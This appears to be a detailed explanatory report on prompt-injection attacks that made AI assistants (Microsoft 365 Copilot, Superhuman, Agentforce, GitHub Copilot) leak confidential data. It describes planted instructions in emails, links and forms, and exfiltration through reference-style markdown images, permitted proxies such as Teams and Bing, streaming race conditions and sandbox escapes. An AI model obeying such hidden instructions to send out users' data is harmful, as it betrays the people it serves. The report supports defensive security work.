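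EchoLeak is a zero-click attack, but the victim must still ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* notes that the user in Aim's demonstration video asks about a subject the email mentions.

The instructions let the model choose the most sensitive item in its input. They also told the "recipient" never to refer to the email, so Copilot did not list it as a source. Aim uses the term "LLM scope violation" for cases like this, where a model follows an outsider's instructions to use internal data. Ravia hopes that a precise name will lead to precise defences. Willison (2025) sees no need for the term, since models have never been able to take the source of their input into account.

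### A link filter and markdown's second notation

Aim first tried to get the data out through a link in Copilot's answer. Copilot removed external links before the user could click them, but only if the model wrote them in the usual notation. Markdown has two. An inline link gives the address directly after the text, while a reference link gives a label there and puts the address on a separate line. These two examples produce the same clickable words:

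```
Inline:      Read [the fire rules](https://example.com/fire).

Reference:   Read [the fire rules][rules].

             [rules]: https://example.com/fire
```

Microsoft's filter removed the first kind and left the second. Its code is not public, but a program that searches for text in square brackets followed directly by an address in round brackets would match only the first example.

The software that displays the answer needs two passes to process reference links, according to *refs.rs*, a file in the markdown parser dmc_parser. It first collects the definitions of all the labels, then matches the labels in the text to them. The filter did not connect the label to the address, which was on a separate line, but the chat page combined them into a working link. Two shorter ways of writing the label also got past the filter.

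The filter could protect users only if it recognised every notation that the chat page turns into a link. Adding reference links to its search patterns would close this gap, but the filter would still miss any other unlisted notation the page accepts, such as raw HTML. Checking the links and images after the page's own parser has produced them is safer, because each then has an explicit address, whichever notation the model used.

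After bypassing two defences, Aim had an attack that required the user to click a link. Markdown images use the same notations as links, with an exclamation mark in front, and the filter also missed reference-style images. Browsers load images without a click, so only the CSP still prevented a zero-click attack.

### A permitted service that fetched the attacker's address

The CSP worked as written and stopped the browser from requesting an image on an outside server when Copilot's answer included one. Its list of allowed image sources did not protect against the one-click version, because the list does not apply to pages that a user opens by clicking.

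Copilot's list of permitted addresses, which Ravia reproduces, has 29 different entries, and 11 begin with an asterisk, which allows every subdomain. Microsoft's 2023 policy for Bing Chat named four addresses and used no asterisks. Copilot's list allowed everything under `sharepoint.com`, `bing.com` and `teams.microsoft.com`, among others, so the researchers looked for a permitted address that would pass their request on.

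Aim first tried SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites. Each customer gets a subdomain there, so an attacker can easily obtain an address that the policy permits. SharePoint no longer lets customers run their own server code on their sites, but it has a function that fetches preview data from an outside page named in the request. This gave Aim a complete attack, although it worked only if the victim was connected to SharePoint and had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

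A service that Teams uses to make link previews did the same without an invitation. In the developer forum post *Unable to load images in Link Unfurling Card*, tmbull (2025) reported that Teams had replaced the image addresses in a preview with addresses on this service. According to the reply, which SC Media attributes to a Microsoft employee, the service is a proxy that retrieves and caches outside images.

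If Maria's firm had used Copilot, the answer to her question would have contained an image address that began with the Teams domain and included a second address, on the attacker's server, ending in the alarm code, 739114. Her browser would have found the Teams domain on the list and sent the request. A Microsoft server would then have requested the second address, and the code would have appeared in the attacker's log. Because her browser would never have contacted the attacker's server, a filter on her office network would have detected only traffic to Teams.

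This is server-side request forgery (SSRF). The CSP would have been enough only if no permitted server sent requests to addresses supplied by others. According to the forum reply, the Teams proxy has strict requirements for the images it receives. Those requirements could not prevent the leak, because the data leaves in the proxy's request, before any image comes back.

Ravia and the forum reply both describe a fetch by Microsoft's server, which the browser cannot detect. Willison instead describes the Teams address as an open redirect, but a redirect would not have worked here because the CSP also covers a redirect's destination.

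The security company Positive Security had warned Microsoft about this preview service four years earlier. According to its report *MS Teams* (2021), it told Microsoft on March 10, 2021 that a neighbouring function would fetch any address it was given, including addresses inside Microsoft's own network. Microsoft closed the case on March 25 and said it would not fix the flaw in the current version. The function still behaved the same way when Positive Security tested it again that December. The report concerned attackers reaching Microsoft's internal machines. Copilot later made it possible to use the same weakness to steal data, because it could read a user's files and put their contents into the address.

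### From the January report to the June disclosure

Adir Gruss, Aim's technical chief, said the team spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked. According to his account in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further related security issues in May. Gruss called the five months "on the (very) high side" and said Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

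Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak*, a case study for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), that the repair was finished in May. Microsoft published its advisory on June 11, the same day Aim released its research. The flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the US standards institute NIST gave it 7.5. Both rated the attack as easy to carry out over a network, without an account or any action by the victim, and the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft also counted a small effect on the integrity of data and a "changed scope", meaning that a flaw in one component exposes resources beyond it. The changed scope alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6.

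Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected. Its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, also lists the flaw as not exploited. Aim knew of no victims either. The stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's Teams servers, so Microsoft was better placed than anyone to look for earlier attacks, but it did not explain in the statement or the advisory how it checked. In Aim's view, customers could not have protected themselves, because no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

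### What is known about the fix

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company could fix the flaw without sending customers an update. In its advisory, Microsoft described the flaw as "fully mitigated" and said users needed to do nothing. It did not say whether it had corrected the link filter, shortened the CSP list, restricted the Teams proxy or done all three. In its statement to Goldman, Microsoft also promised further protections but did not name them.

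Reddy and Gujral mention two changes. One removes reference-style links and embedded images from external content before the model reads it. The other "reportedly" lets organisations restrict Copilot's use of external messages in some contexts. They worked only from public material and cite no Microsoft document for either change.

Stripping links from incoming mail would not be enough, because the model can write a link that the email did not contain. Embrace The Red documents a 2023 attack on Bing Chat in which the hostile text had the model assemble an image from separate characters, so there was no finished image to strip out. The output filter and the Teams proxy would still have needed repair. Microsoft also did not remove every permitted service that could fetch outside addresses. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a 2026 attack on Copilot that used Bing to fetch them, as EchoLeak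 had used the Teams proxy.

### Remedies in the AAAI case study

Reddy and Gujral propose many defences. Some remove or narrow an exfiltration channel, others try to recognise an attack or a secret, and two more concern how the model treats outside text. The table shows how the main proposals apply to the EchoLeak email.

| Proposal | What it relies on | Effect on EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| CSP with few domains and no asterisks | Closing a channel | Blocks the image if the Teams proxy is not on the list |
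| Allowlist for every address in an answer | Closing a channel | Blocks the link; blocks the image if the check covers the address inside the Teams address |
| Image proxy that accepts only signed addresses | Closing a channel | Blocks the image if the software never signs addresses the model wrote |
| User approval before outside contact | A person's decision | Stops the request if the user refuses |
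| Filters for known injection phrases | Recognising an attack | Likely to miss an email that reads like office mail |
| Second model that checks inputs and outputs | Recognising an attack | Uncertain |
| Scanners for secrets or random-looking text | Recognising the data | Uncertain, since the model can reword or encode a secret |
| Tags that mark outside text as untrusted | The model's obedience | Uncertain |
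| No outside mail in answers about internal matters | Keeping the email out of the input | Stops the attack for those questions |

The signed proxy fits this case especially well. When Teams makes a genuine preview, its software could add a cryptographic signature to the image address, and the proxy could refuse any address without a valid signature. The address in Copilot's answer would have had no signature, because the model has no access to the key. Reddy and Gujral also want signatures to expire so that an attacker can't keep reusing an old one.

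They recommend that the CSP permit only the company's own domains that the application needs, but the Teams domain is Microsoft's own. Even a short list of the company's own domains can include a server that fetches any address it receives, so whoever writes the list also has to check what each permitted server does with a request.

Reddy and Gujral also present a grid that predicts which defences would stop each stage. They predict that address allowlists, strict CSPs, signed proxies and human approval would stop the zero-click leak, and that tagged input and monitoring of outgoing data would not. These predictions are based on arguments rather than measurements. A note on the grid refers to "our tests", but Reddy and Gujral state in their limitations section that they ran no experiments.

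The grid also includes a prediction that restricting answers to internal sources would fail, but according to the text, EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' mail for questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, because an email cannot instruct a model that never reads it. However, Copilot could then no longer combine a supplier's email with the firm's own files unless the user asked it to. Later controls for excluding external or labelled mail involve the same trade-off.

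### Microsoft's defence policy of July 2025

A month after the disclosure, the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products, described Microsoft's three layers of defense against indirect prompt injection.

The first layer tries to keep the model from obeying outside text. Besides putting warnings in the model's standing instructions, Microsoft uses Spotlighting, which puts random markers around the outside text, inserts a special character throughout it, or encodes all of it. Microsoft then instructs the model not to follow orders in text marked this way. Reddy and Gujral describe similar tagging as a hard separation, but Microsoft classes Spotlighting as probabilistic because the model may still obey the text. The second layer, detection, is also probabilistic. It relies on a classifier called Prompt Shields, which Microsoft trains on known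 injection techniques.

The third layer limits the damage when the first two fail. Microsoft says it does not rely on blocking every injection and designs its systems so that a successful one need not harm customers. It compares this to the protections that stop attackers from exploiting memory errors that programmers have missed. The layer includes access controls on data and user approval for risky actions.

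It also includes fixed blocks on known ways to send data out, such as markdown images. After a report from Johann Rehberger, Microsoft "took steps to deterministically block" exfiltration through such images, and it later did the same for certain untrusted links. Microsoft does not describe the mechanism or name the product in the post, though Rehberger's 2023 Bing Chat report fits the description. Microsoft says it also protects against variants of each reported flaw.

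EchoLeak was a variant in this sense, because it used the same image channel with a different notation and routed the request through a permitted server. The post does not mention EchoLeak. The unpredictability of AI and the number of possible attacks, which Gruss blamed for the failure of Microsoft's defences, explain only part of what happened. The link filter, the CSP and the Teams proxy are ordinary software and would have let the same request through every time. Microsoft could have found those gaps with conventional tests, by writing a link in every notation the chat page accepts and checking which permitted servers fetch outside addresses.

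Microsoft has also continued to invest in detection. In July 2026, it announced that Defender for Office 365, its email security product, would scan incoming mail for prompt injections and quarantine those it identified with high confidence (Microsoft, 2026). The feature is on by default for customers with the more expensive plans. It may catch many crude attacks before Copilot can retrieve them, but it faces the same difficulty as the classifier that Aim's email got past in 2025.

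## SearchLeak and ReLeak: new exits from Microsoft Copilot in 2026

Researchers got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through Bing twice in 2026. The content security policy (CSP) that failed to stop EchoLeak in 2025 also allowed images from every address under `bing.com`, and Bing has a service that fetches outside addresses. SearchLeak used that service and needed one click. Microsoft announced on June 4 that it had fixed the flaw. On December 3, the team behind EchoLeak disclosed ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks. One went through Bing, one through files that Copilot saved, and one through the sandbox where Copilot runs code.

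### A prompt inside a search link

In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) describes the attack, which he developed at the security company Varonis. It targeted Copilot Enterprise Search, which looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. Like many search pages, the Copilot page accepted a query in its web address so that people could save or share a search. But Copilot treated this text as a prompt and followed any instructions in it as soon as the page opened, so an attacker could write the prompt by writing the link.

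If Maria's firm had used this product, an attacker could have sent her a link to the genuine Microsoft 365 site. The text after the question mark in the link would have instructed Copilot to find the alarm code in her mail and put it in the address of an image. After a single click, Copilot would have searched with Maria's permissions, without her typing anything. According to Taler, the attack could reach emails, calendar entries, meeting notes and any indexed file the victim could open. In his demonstration, Copilot leaked an email title that contained a security code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that such codes often stay valid for several minutes, long enough for a thief to use one.

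Phishing filters were unlikely to stop the link because it led to a Microsoft domain. Microsoft's markers for untrusted text were also poorly suited to this attack, because they are meant for emails and documents that reach the model alongside the user's request, and these instructions arrived as the request itself.

The search page treated opening a search link as a request to run the search in it. That is reasonable for an ordinary search engine, where the worst result is a list of useless pages. For an assistant that follows instructions, the page could instead put the text in the search box and wait for the user to press Enter. Maria could then have noticed a strange paragraph in place of a query, though a hurried user might press Enter anyway. Tenable reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's web page had also accepted prompts from its address.

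### An image that loaded before the check

Copilot's software checked answers for HTML, the language of web pages, and wrapped them in a code block. A browser displays HTML inside a code block as plain text, so it doesn't request the image that an image tag points to. However, the software added the code block only after the model had finished its answer.

Chat assistants usually stream their answers, so the page displays text while the model is still writing. During streaming, Copilot's page passed raw HTML to the browser, which requested an image as soon as its tag was complete. The check turned the tag into harmless text only when the answer ended, after the browser had sent the request.

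Suppose an answer takes eight seconds to write and the image tag is complete after two. The browser sends the request almost immediately, and the check runs about six seconds too late. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two processes happens first. The remedy is to change the order:

```
SearchLeak:   receive text → display it → answer ends → neutralise HTML
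Safe order:   receive text → neutralise HTML → display it
```

The check has to finish before the browser gets anything it can act on, because a network request can't be taken back once the server at the other end has received the address. A late check can work for some other problems. If an assistant writes an insult, for example, the page can limit the harm by deleting it a few seconds later.

Holding back the whole answer until the check has run would achieve this, but users would have to wait eight seconds for the first word. Checking each piece of text as it arrives is faster, but a tag may be split across two pieces, neither of which looks like an image. Escaping avoids this problem by replacing every character that could open a tag with a code that displays the same character, so the browser never receives a tag. The page can still show headings and lists if its own software creates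 them from the model's markdown. Taler similarly recommends treating streamed output as untrusted and cleaning it at the moment of display.

The browser checks the CSP before every request, so the CSP would have blocked an image on the attacker's own server no matter how early the tag appeared. SearchLeak therefore needed a permitted domain that would pass the data on to the attacker.

### Bing as a proxy

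Bing lets people search with a picture by supplying its web address, and Bing's servers fetch the picture for analysis. SearchLeak made Copilot write an image address that pointed to this feature and contained a second address, on the attacker's server, with the stolen text in it. The browser sent the request because Bing was on the list of allowed sites, and a Bing server then requested the second address.

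This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), as in EchoLeak, but it uses Bing's image search instead of the Teams preview service. Ravia had published Copilot's list, including the Bing entry, a year earlier.

Removing the asterisk from that entry would not necessarily have helped, because the image search runs on `www.bing.com`, one of only four addresses in Microsoft's 2023 policy for Bing Chat. Taler advises companies to check their lists for domains that fetch user-supplied addresses and to treat each one as a possible exfiltration channel.

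Microsoft could also have restricted Bing's image search. People open it as a page, and other sites have little reason to load it as an image. Modern browsers label each request with its purpose, so Bing's servers could fetch nothing when a request comes from an image tag on another site.

SearchLeak needed all three weaknesses, as Taler stresses. Without the prompt in the link, the attacker could not have put an image in the answer. If the check had run in time, the image would have stayed text, and without Bing the CSP would have blocked the request. Fixing any one of these would have stopped SearchLeak but left the other two available for another attack. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-42824, describes the flaw as fully mitigated but does not specify what the company changed.

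### A critical flaw with a score of 6.5

Microsoft labelled SearchLeak "critical" but gave it a base score of 6.5 out of 10, which is medium. Both ratings are defensible because they measure different things.

The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula. Microsoft's inputs describe an attack that is easy to carry out over a network and needs no account, but does need an action by the victim. The attack exposes a lot of data without altering any or interrupting the service. For such a flaw, the formula adds a figure for impact to a figure for ease of attack, then rounds up to the next tenth:

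```
Impact           6.42 × 0.56                         = 3.595
Ease of attack   8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62    = 2.835
Base score       3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, rounded up   = 6.5
```

The 0.62 represents the victim's click. For an attack that needs no action by the victim, this factor is 0.85 and the score becomes 7.5. The US National Vulnerability Database lists that higher score, according to vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026). The scores differ because Microsoft's June 4 entry in the change log of *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) requires an action by the victim, while an analysis added on June 8 assumes none. Microsoft's version fits the attack better, since nothing happens until someone opens the link.

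The formula also limits a flaw that exposes data but changes nothing to a score of 8.6, below its own "critical" range, which starts at 9.0. EchoLeak reached 9.3 only because Microsoft also counted a small effect on data integrity.

Microsoft's severity label depends mainly on how sensitive the exposed data is, and a mailbox is equally sensitive whether the attack needs one click or none. Ease of attack is a further consideration. Microsoft's severity table for online services puts customer data in the most sensitive class and rates injection flaws that affect this class as critical.

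There is still a case for a lower label. A 2024 version of Microsoft's separate table for AI systems rates data theft by prompt injection as "critical" if it needs no click but only "important" if it needs one. SearchLeak needed a click, so it would have been "important" under that rule. Microsoft instead recorded it as command injection, a category in the table for online services, and did not explain why.

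A flaw's severity label can affect whether the public hears about it. Cloud companies used to keep quiet about flaws they could fix without customers doing anything. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to publish catalogue numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers don't need to act. That promise would not have covered SearchLeak if Microsoft had rated it "important".

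### Reprompt and CoSnitch

Taler had already used a prompt in a link against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack called Reprompt. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) describes how one click on a link in an email led Copilot to send out the user's name, location and details from past chats. The theft got past security software on the victim's computer and continued after the victim closed the chat. Fixed rules against this kind of theft have to operate where the assistant's session runs, because the user's computer may no longer be involved.

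Varonis disclosed another attack on Copilot, CoSnitch, in August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the attack got past Copilot's guardrails by combining malicious links with instructions planted in Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. A check that examines only the current conversation is weak against planted memories, because the hostile text arrived earlier and now looks like the assistant's own notes. Rehberger and Radware had exploited ChatGPT's memory in a similar way. Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-24301, on its own servers.

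### ReLeak: three exits from one unread email

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes the next set of attacks. It came from Cato AI Labs, the former Aim team, which joined Cato Networks when it bought Aim Security in September 2025. As with EchoLeak, each attack began with an email that the victim did not have to open, and took effect when Copilot retrieved that email to answer an ordinary work question.

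Microsoft's detection of injected prompts failed against all three attacks. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot did not obey direct commands but could be fooled by instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Aim's email had got past the classifier in much the same way in 2025. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the Cato researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since.

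The three attacks differ in what Copilot produced and which machine then contacted the attacker:

| What Copilot produced | Machine that contacted the attacker | Flaw number | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image in its answer | A Bing server | CVE-2026-124115 | November 15 |
| A link in a saved file | A Microsoft server that processes stored files | CVE-2026-124132 | November 11 |
| A program | The code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | September 17 |

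Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft therefore took 28 to 50 days to fix the sandbox flaw, 83 to 105 days to fix the file flaw, and 87 to 109 days to fix the Bing flaw. Cato knew of no real attacks that had used the flaws.

### Bing a second time

In the image attack, Copilot put confidential data in an image address, the victim's browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes the similarity to SearchLeak, which needed at least one click, but only to deliver the prompt. Cato delivered the prompt by email instead, which produced a zero-click attack with much the same exit.

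Two attacks that became public within six months used Bing's image fetching to carry data out. Cato's earliest report reached Microsoft eight weeks after the company had declared SearchLeak fully mitigated. If Cato used the same Bing feature as Varonis, Microsoft's earlier repair must have dealt with the search link or the late check and left the exit open. If Cato used another feature, Microsoft had closed one exit but left a similar one open. Neither would be unusual for a company under pressure to stop a particular attack. Copilot reads mail from strangers every day, which gives attackers chances to find another way in, and a repair that blocks only the first way in leaves the exit open to them.

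### A file that leaked after the chat had ended

Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in a company's OneDrive or SharePoint storage. In the file attack, the email made Copilot save a document containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's software later processed the new file in the background and opened the link, although nobody had opened the file. In Cato's tests, the attacker's server received the request one to eight minutes after the chat ended, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026).

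Suppose Maria had asked Copilot for a short report on the firm's building projects. She would have received a normal-looking document containing a link, perhaps in a footnote, that ended in the code 739114. Even if she had deleted the file that afternoon without clicking anything, the code would have been in the attacker's log since the morning.

The mistake was to assume that a link in a stored document does nothing until a person clicks it. A Microsoft server sent the request, so neither controls on the chat page nor a filter on Maria's office network could have stopped it. The leak would also be harder to investigate, because an administrator would have to connect a finished chat with a request that another system made several minutes later.

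Microsoft could check addresses when Copilot saves a file, using the same rules it applies to addresses in an answer. That requires a separate check for each file format, since a PDF and a spreadsheet store links differently. Microsoft could instead stop the background software from opening addresses outside the company, which would cover every format but disable any feature that depends on such requests.

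### Code that left a sealed sandbox

Copilot's code interpreter runs Python programs that the model writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, and Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that such sandboxes have no network traffic in either direction. But Cato got around the restrictions and had a program send confidential data straight to an outside server.

This was the most direct of the three exits because the attacker did not need Bing or a file service to pass the data on. A program can also put data in the body of a request, which can hold entire files, whereas a web address usually holds a few thousand characters at most.

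A complete ban on network traffic, unlike an allowlist, leaves no permitted domains to examine. But a sandbox still needs some connection to the machines around it to receive files and return results. The ban fails if any such connection leads beyond those machines, as domain-name lookups did in ChatGPT's sandbox. Copilot's sandboxes failed in other ways. In August, Knight (2026) reported in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* that researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs had used a Word document to break out of one into Azure, Microsoft's cloud. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes another bypass, which let an attacker read mail, files and chat history.

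The sandbox flaw's score rose from an initial 7.4 to 8.6. Under CVSS, pure data theft with a changed scope scores 7.4 if the victim must take some action and 8.6 if not. Microsoft may at first have counted the user's question to Copilot as such an action, which would be strange because asking questions is the normal way to use Copilot. Microsoft also labelled this flaw critical, although 8.6 is only "high" on the CVSS scale. The catalogue entries for the other two flaws were still empty when Cato published, so their scores were not yet public.

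### New abilities and the services behind them

Faisal points out that each ability Copilot gained, from displaying images to writing files and running code, became another way for data to leave. This happens because each ability involves a different machine, which needs its own rule. When Microsoft adds an ability, it has to work out which machines might contact the outside as a result, including machines that other teams run.

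Some of those machines are much easier to restrict than others. The sandbox should have no outside traffic at all, so any connection is a fault. Software that processes stored files can probably manage with a short list of destinations. Bing has to visit the whole web, so Microsoft can't limit it to a list of permitted sites. Its rule has to depend on where a request comes from and why, so that a person searching with a picture can supply any address but a Copilot answer can't. This may be partly why the Bing flaw took longest to fix, though Microsoft has not explained the order of its repairs.

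Finding such exits is also becoming easier. According to Antipov, Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Microsoft can run the same kind of search on its own products before release, with the advantage of seeing the network traffic on both sides. Companies can also give the code interpreter to agents they build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, and Cato had not established whether those agents had the same flaw.

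## Permitted domains that carried data out: Superhuman, Salesforce and GitHub

EchoLeak and SearchLeak got past Microsoft's content security policy (CSP) because a permitted server fetched outside addresses. Data could also leak through three other vendors' lists of permitted domains, even though browsers enforced those lists as written. Superhuman's email program allowed images from a Google domain where anyone can create a form and read the answers. Salesforce allowed images from a domain whose registration had lapsed, and a security company bought it for $5. GitHub's image proxy accepted only addresses that GitHub had signed, but anyone could get an address signed.

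### A Google Form on Superhuman's list

Superhuman Mail is an email program with an AI assistant that answers questions about the user's inbox. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack that began when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. The assistant retrieved the emails from the past hour, including an unopened one with hidden instructions to offer the user a feedback form about the search results. The instructions included the address of the attacker's Google Form.

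A Google Form's web address can include answers, and one version of this address submits them as soon as a browser requests it. The assistant put the text of the user's emails into such an address and displayed it as a markdown image. Superhuman's CSP blocked unknown domains but allowed `docs.google.com`, which hosts Google Forms, so the browser sent the request. Google saved the emails as a response, and the attacker could read them on the form's results page.

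Browsers normally fetch data with GET requests and submit it with POST requests. Images load with GET, so someone listing permitted image sources may assume that the permitted requests only read data. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, traces the flaw to the CSP entry and notes that Google Forms also stores data sent by GET. A narrower entry might have helped, because a CSP can name a folder as well as a domain, and Google keeps its forms in a separate folder on `docs.google.com`.

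PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails in one answer and parts of more than 40 in another. The emails included financial, legal and medical information. PromptArmor reported the attack late on Friday, December 5, 2025. Superhuman temporarily disabled the vulnerable features on Monday, released a first patch on Tuesday and extended the fixes to other parts of its products on December 18. PromptArmor reported further findings on January 5, 2026, which Superhuman patched on January 11, and published its account the next day. It did not give the flaw a severity score or say whether the lasting fix removed `docs.google.com` from the list of permitted domains.

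Shortening the image list would not have been enough, because Superhuman Mail's assistant could also open web pages, and an image list does not cover those requests. PromptArmor had it open an address on an attacker's server with email text attached. Superhuman Go, a newer assistant that reads web pages and connected services, loaded an image directly from the attacker's domain, so the attacker did not need Google.

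PromptArmor later used a Google Form against Codex, an OpenAI agent that had expanded from programming to everyday tasks such as sorting email. According to *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, PromptArmor reported the flaw on April 21, 2026, and disclosed it on May 21, after OpenAI had fixed it. It is unclear whether Codex had a list of permitted image domains. OpenAI's exact-address rule of January 2026 would have caught the request, so the rule evidently did not cover these images.

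### An expired domain on Salesforce's list

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of their customers and sales, and Agentforce is Salesforce's AI agent for working with those records. Many companies put a Salesforce form called Web-to-Lead on their public websites. Whatever a visitor enters becomes a record of a possible customer, or "lead". Noma Security showed that a visitor could use this form to plant instructions for Agentforce, and called the attack ForcedLeak. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces Noma's report.

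The form's description field holds 42,000 characters, while most fields hold 80 or fewer. Noma's instructions stayed in the lead's record until an employee asked Agentforce to check the lead and answer its questions. Agentforce then looked up the email addresses of the company's other leads and added them to an image URL. Noma says sales plans, internal messages and years of customer history were also at risk.

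The image had to come from a domain on Salesforce's list. The list had 22 entries, 15 of them with an asterisk that allowed every subdomain. The registration for one entry, `my-salesforce-cms.com`, had expired. If a company doesn't renew a domain name, anyone can eventually register it. A browser enforcing a CSP compares domain names and doesn't check who owns them. Noma bought the domain, connected it to a server that logged requests, and received the leads' email addresses.

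An attacker might not have needed to buy a domain, because the list also allowed every address under `amazonaws.com`, where Amazon's cloud customers store files and run services. Rehberger had sent ChatGPT data to a storage account on a Microsoft domain and read it in the account's log. An Amazon customer could have tried the same against Agentforce. Noma ran its own logging server on Amazon's cloud but does not report testing this. If Salesforce had only bought back the expired domain, this possibility would have remained.

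Noma rated ForcedLeak 9.4 out of 10. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, the first rating was 9.1. Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it on July 31. In August, Salesforce began requiring a person to confirm certain Agentforce actions, such as updating a contact or resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* gives prompt injection as the reason. Confirming those actions could not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the attack needed only an image in an answer.

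According to Martin (2025) in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, Salesforce made the main repair on September 8, when it began enforcing a separate list, Trusted URLs, for its AI agents. It also regained control of the expired domain. Noma published its findings on September 25.

### Trusted URLs

Salesforce fixed the flaw by changing the list of permitted domains, without removing images or links. Agents may use standard Salesforce addresses by default, but an administrator has to approve any others. According to The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce told customers that the services underlying Agentforce would enforce the rule. Enforcement therefore does not depend on the browser. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that Salesforce's software replaces any untrusted address in an agent's answer with `[URL_REDACTED]`. This covers links and images, including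 addresses inside HTML and style code.

Each customer now has to keep its own list safe. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that administrators can use asterisks in entries and that each entry applies to the company's whole Salesforce system, not just to its agents. An administrator who adds a domain for another page may therefore also open it to Agentforce. PromptArmor advises against asterisks that cover sites where outsiders can publish content, and recommends blocking images from a trusted domain unless the agent needs them.

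Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells customers to add their outside data sources and gives `https://docs.google.com` as the example, the same entry that let data out of Superhuman. An administrator may have good reason to add it, since employees need links to their documents, but a link to an attacker's Google Form has the same domain. If a hijacked agent put customer data in such a link, Salesforce's software would leave it in place, and an employee who clicked it would submit the data.

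Trusted URLs also cannot control data that leaves by email. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed PipeLeak, which began with the same kind of public form. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes how Agentforce retrieved many lead records and emailed them to an outsider. Salesforce called the leak "configuration-specific" because customers could require a person to approve emails. Capsule answered that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Salesforce is right that approval can stop this leak, but Capsule has a good point about the default, since companies that install an agent to save work are unlikely to turn on optional approval.

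### Signed images at GitHub

GitHub built its image proxy, later called Camo, long before it had an AI assistant. One purpose was to stop browsers from warning about insecure images on secure pages, as GitHub's *Sidejack Prevention Phase 3* explains. By 2017, GitHub was also using Camo to prevent data theft.

In a review commissioned by GitHub (GitHub, 2017), the security firm Cure53 assumed that an attacker could already insert HTML into a GitHub page and looked for ways to steal data despite the CSP. One method uses an image tag whose address has an opening quotation mark but no closing one. The browser treats the text that follows on the page as part of the address and sends it to the server named in that address. GitHub had limited images to a few domains to prevent this, but Cure53 found that some of those domains belonged to outside services that could carry the data to an attacker.

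One was Google Analytics, which counts visits to websites. Anyone can open an account there, and an image request can record an event in that account with any text attached. Another was Gravatar, which supplies profile pictures. A request to Gravatar can name a fallback picture on another site. If the person has no profile picture, Gravatar redirects the browser to an image proxy on `wp.com`, which fetches the fallback. GitHub had not known about this feature. Its list allowed both Gravatar and `wp.com`, so the redirect passed the browser's check as well.

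GitHub removed both services from its image list and displayed Gravatar pictures through Camo, which works as follows:

```
1. A user writes the address of an outside image.
2. GitHub computes a signature from that address and a secret key.
3. GitHub replaces the address with
   camo.githubusercontent.com/<signature>/<encoded original address>
4. A reader's browser requests the new address.
5. Camo computes the signature again. If the two match,
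   it fetches the original image and passes it to the browser.
```

A signature is a short code that only someone with the key can compute, and changing one character of the original address makes the signature invalid. GitHub reasoned that attackers could not use Camo because they would have to know the complete address in advance, including a secret they had not yet seen. That reasoning was sound for the unclosed image tag, which adds whatever text comes next to the address.

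### CamoLeak

GitHub Copilot Chat answers questions about code. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found a way to steal private code and other secrets through the version on GitHub's website. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how he put instructions in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. GitHub allows hidden comments in a pull request's description, so people reading the page did not see the instructions. When another user asked Copilot about the pull request, it read the instructions and followed them with that user's permissions, which could include access to private projects.

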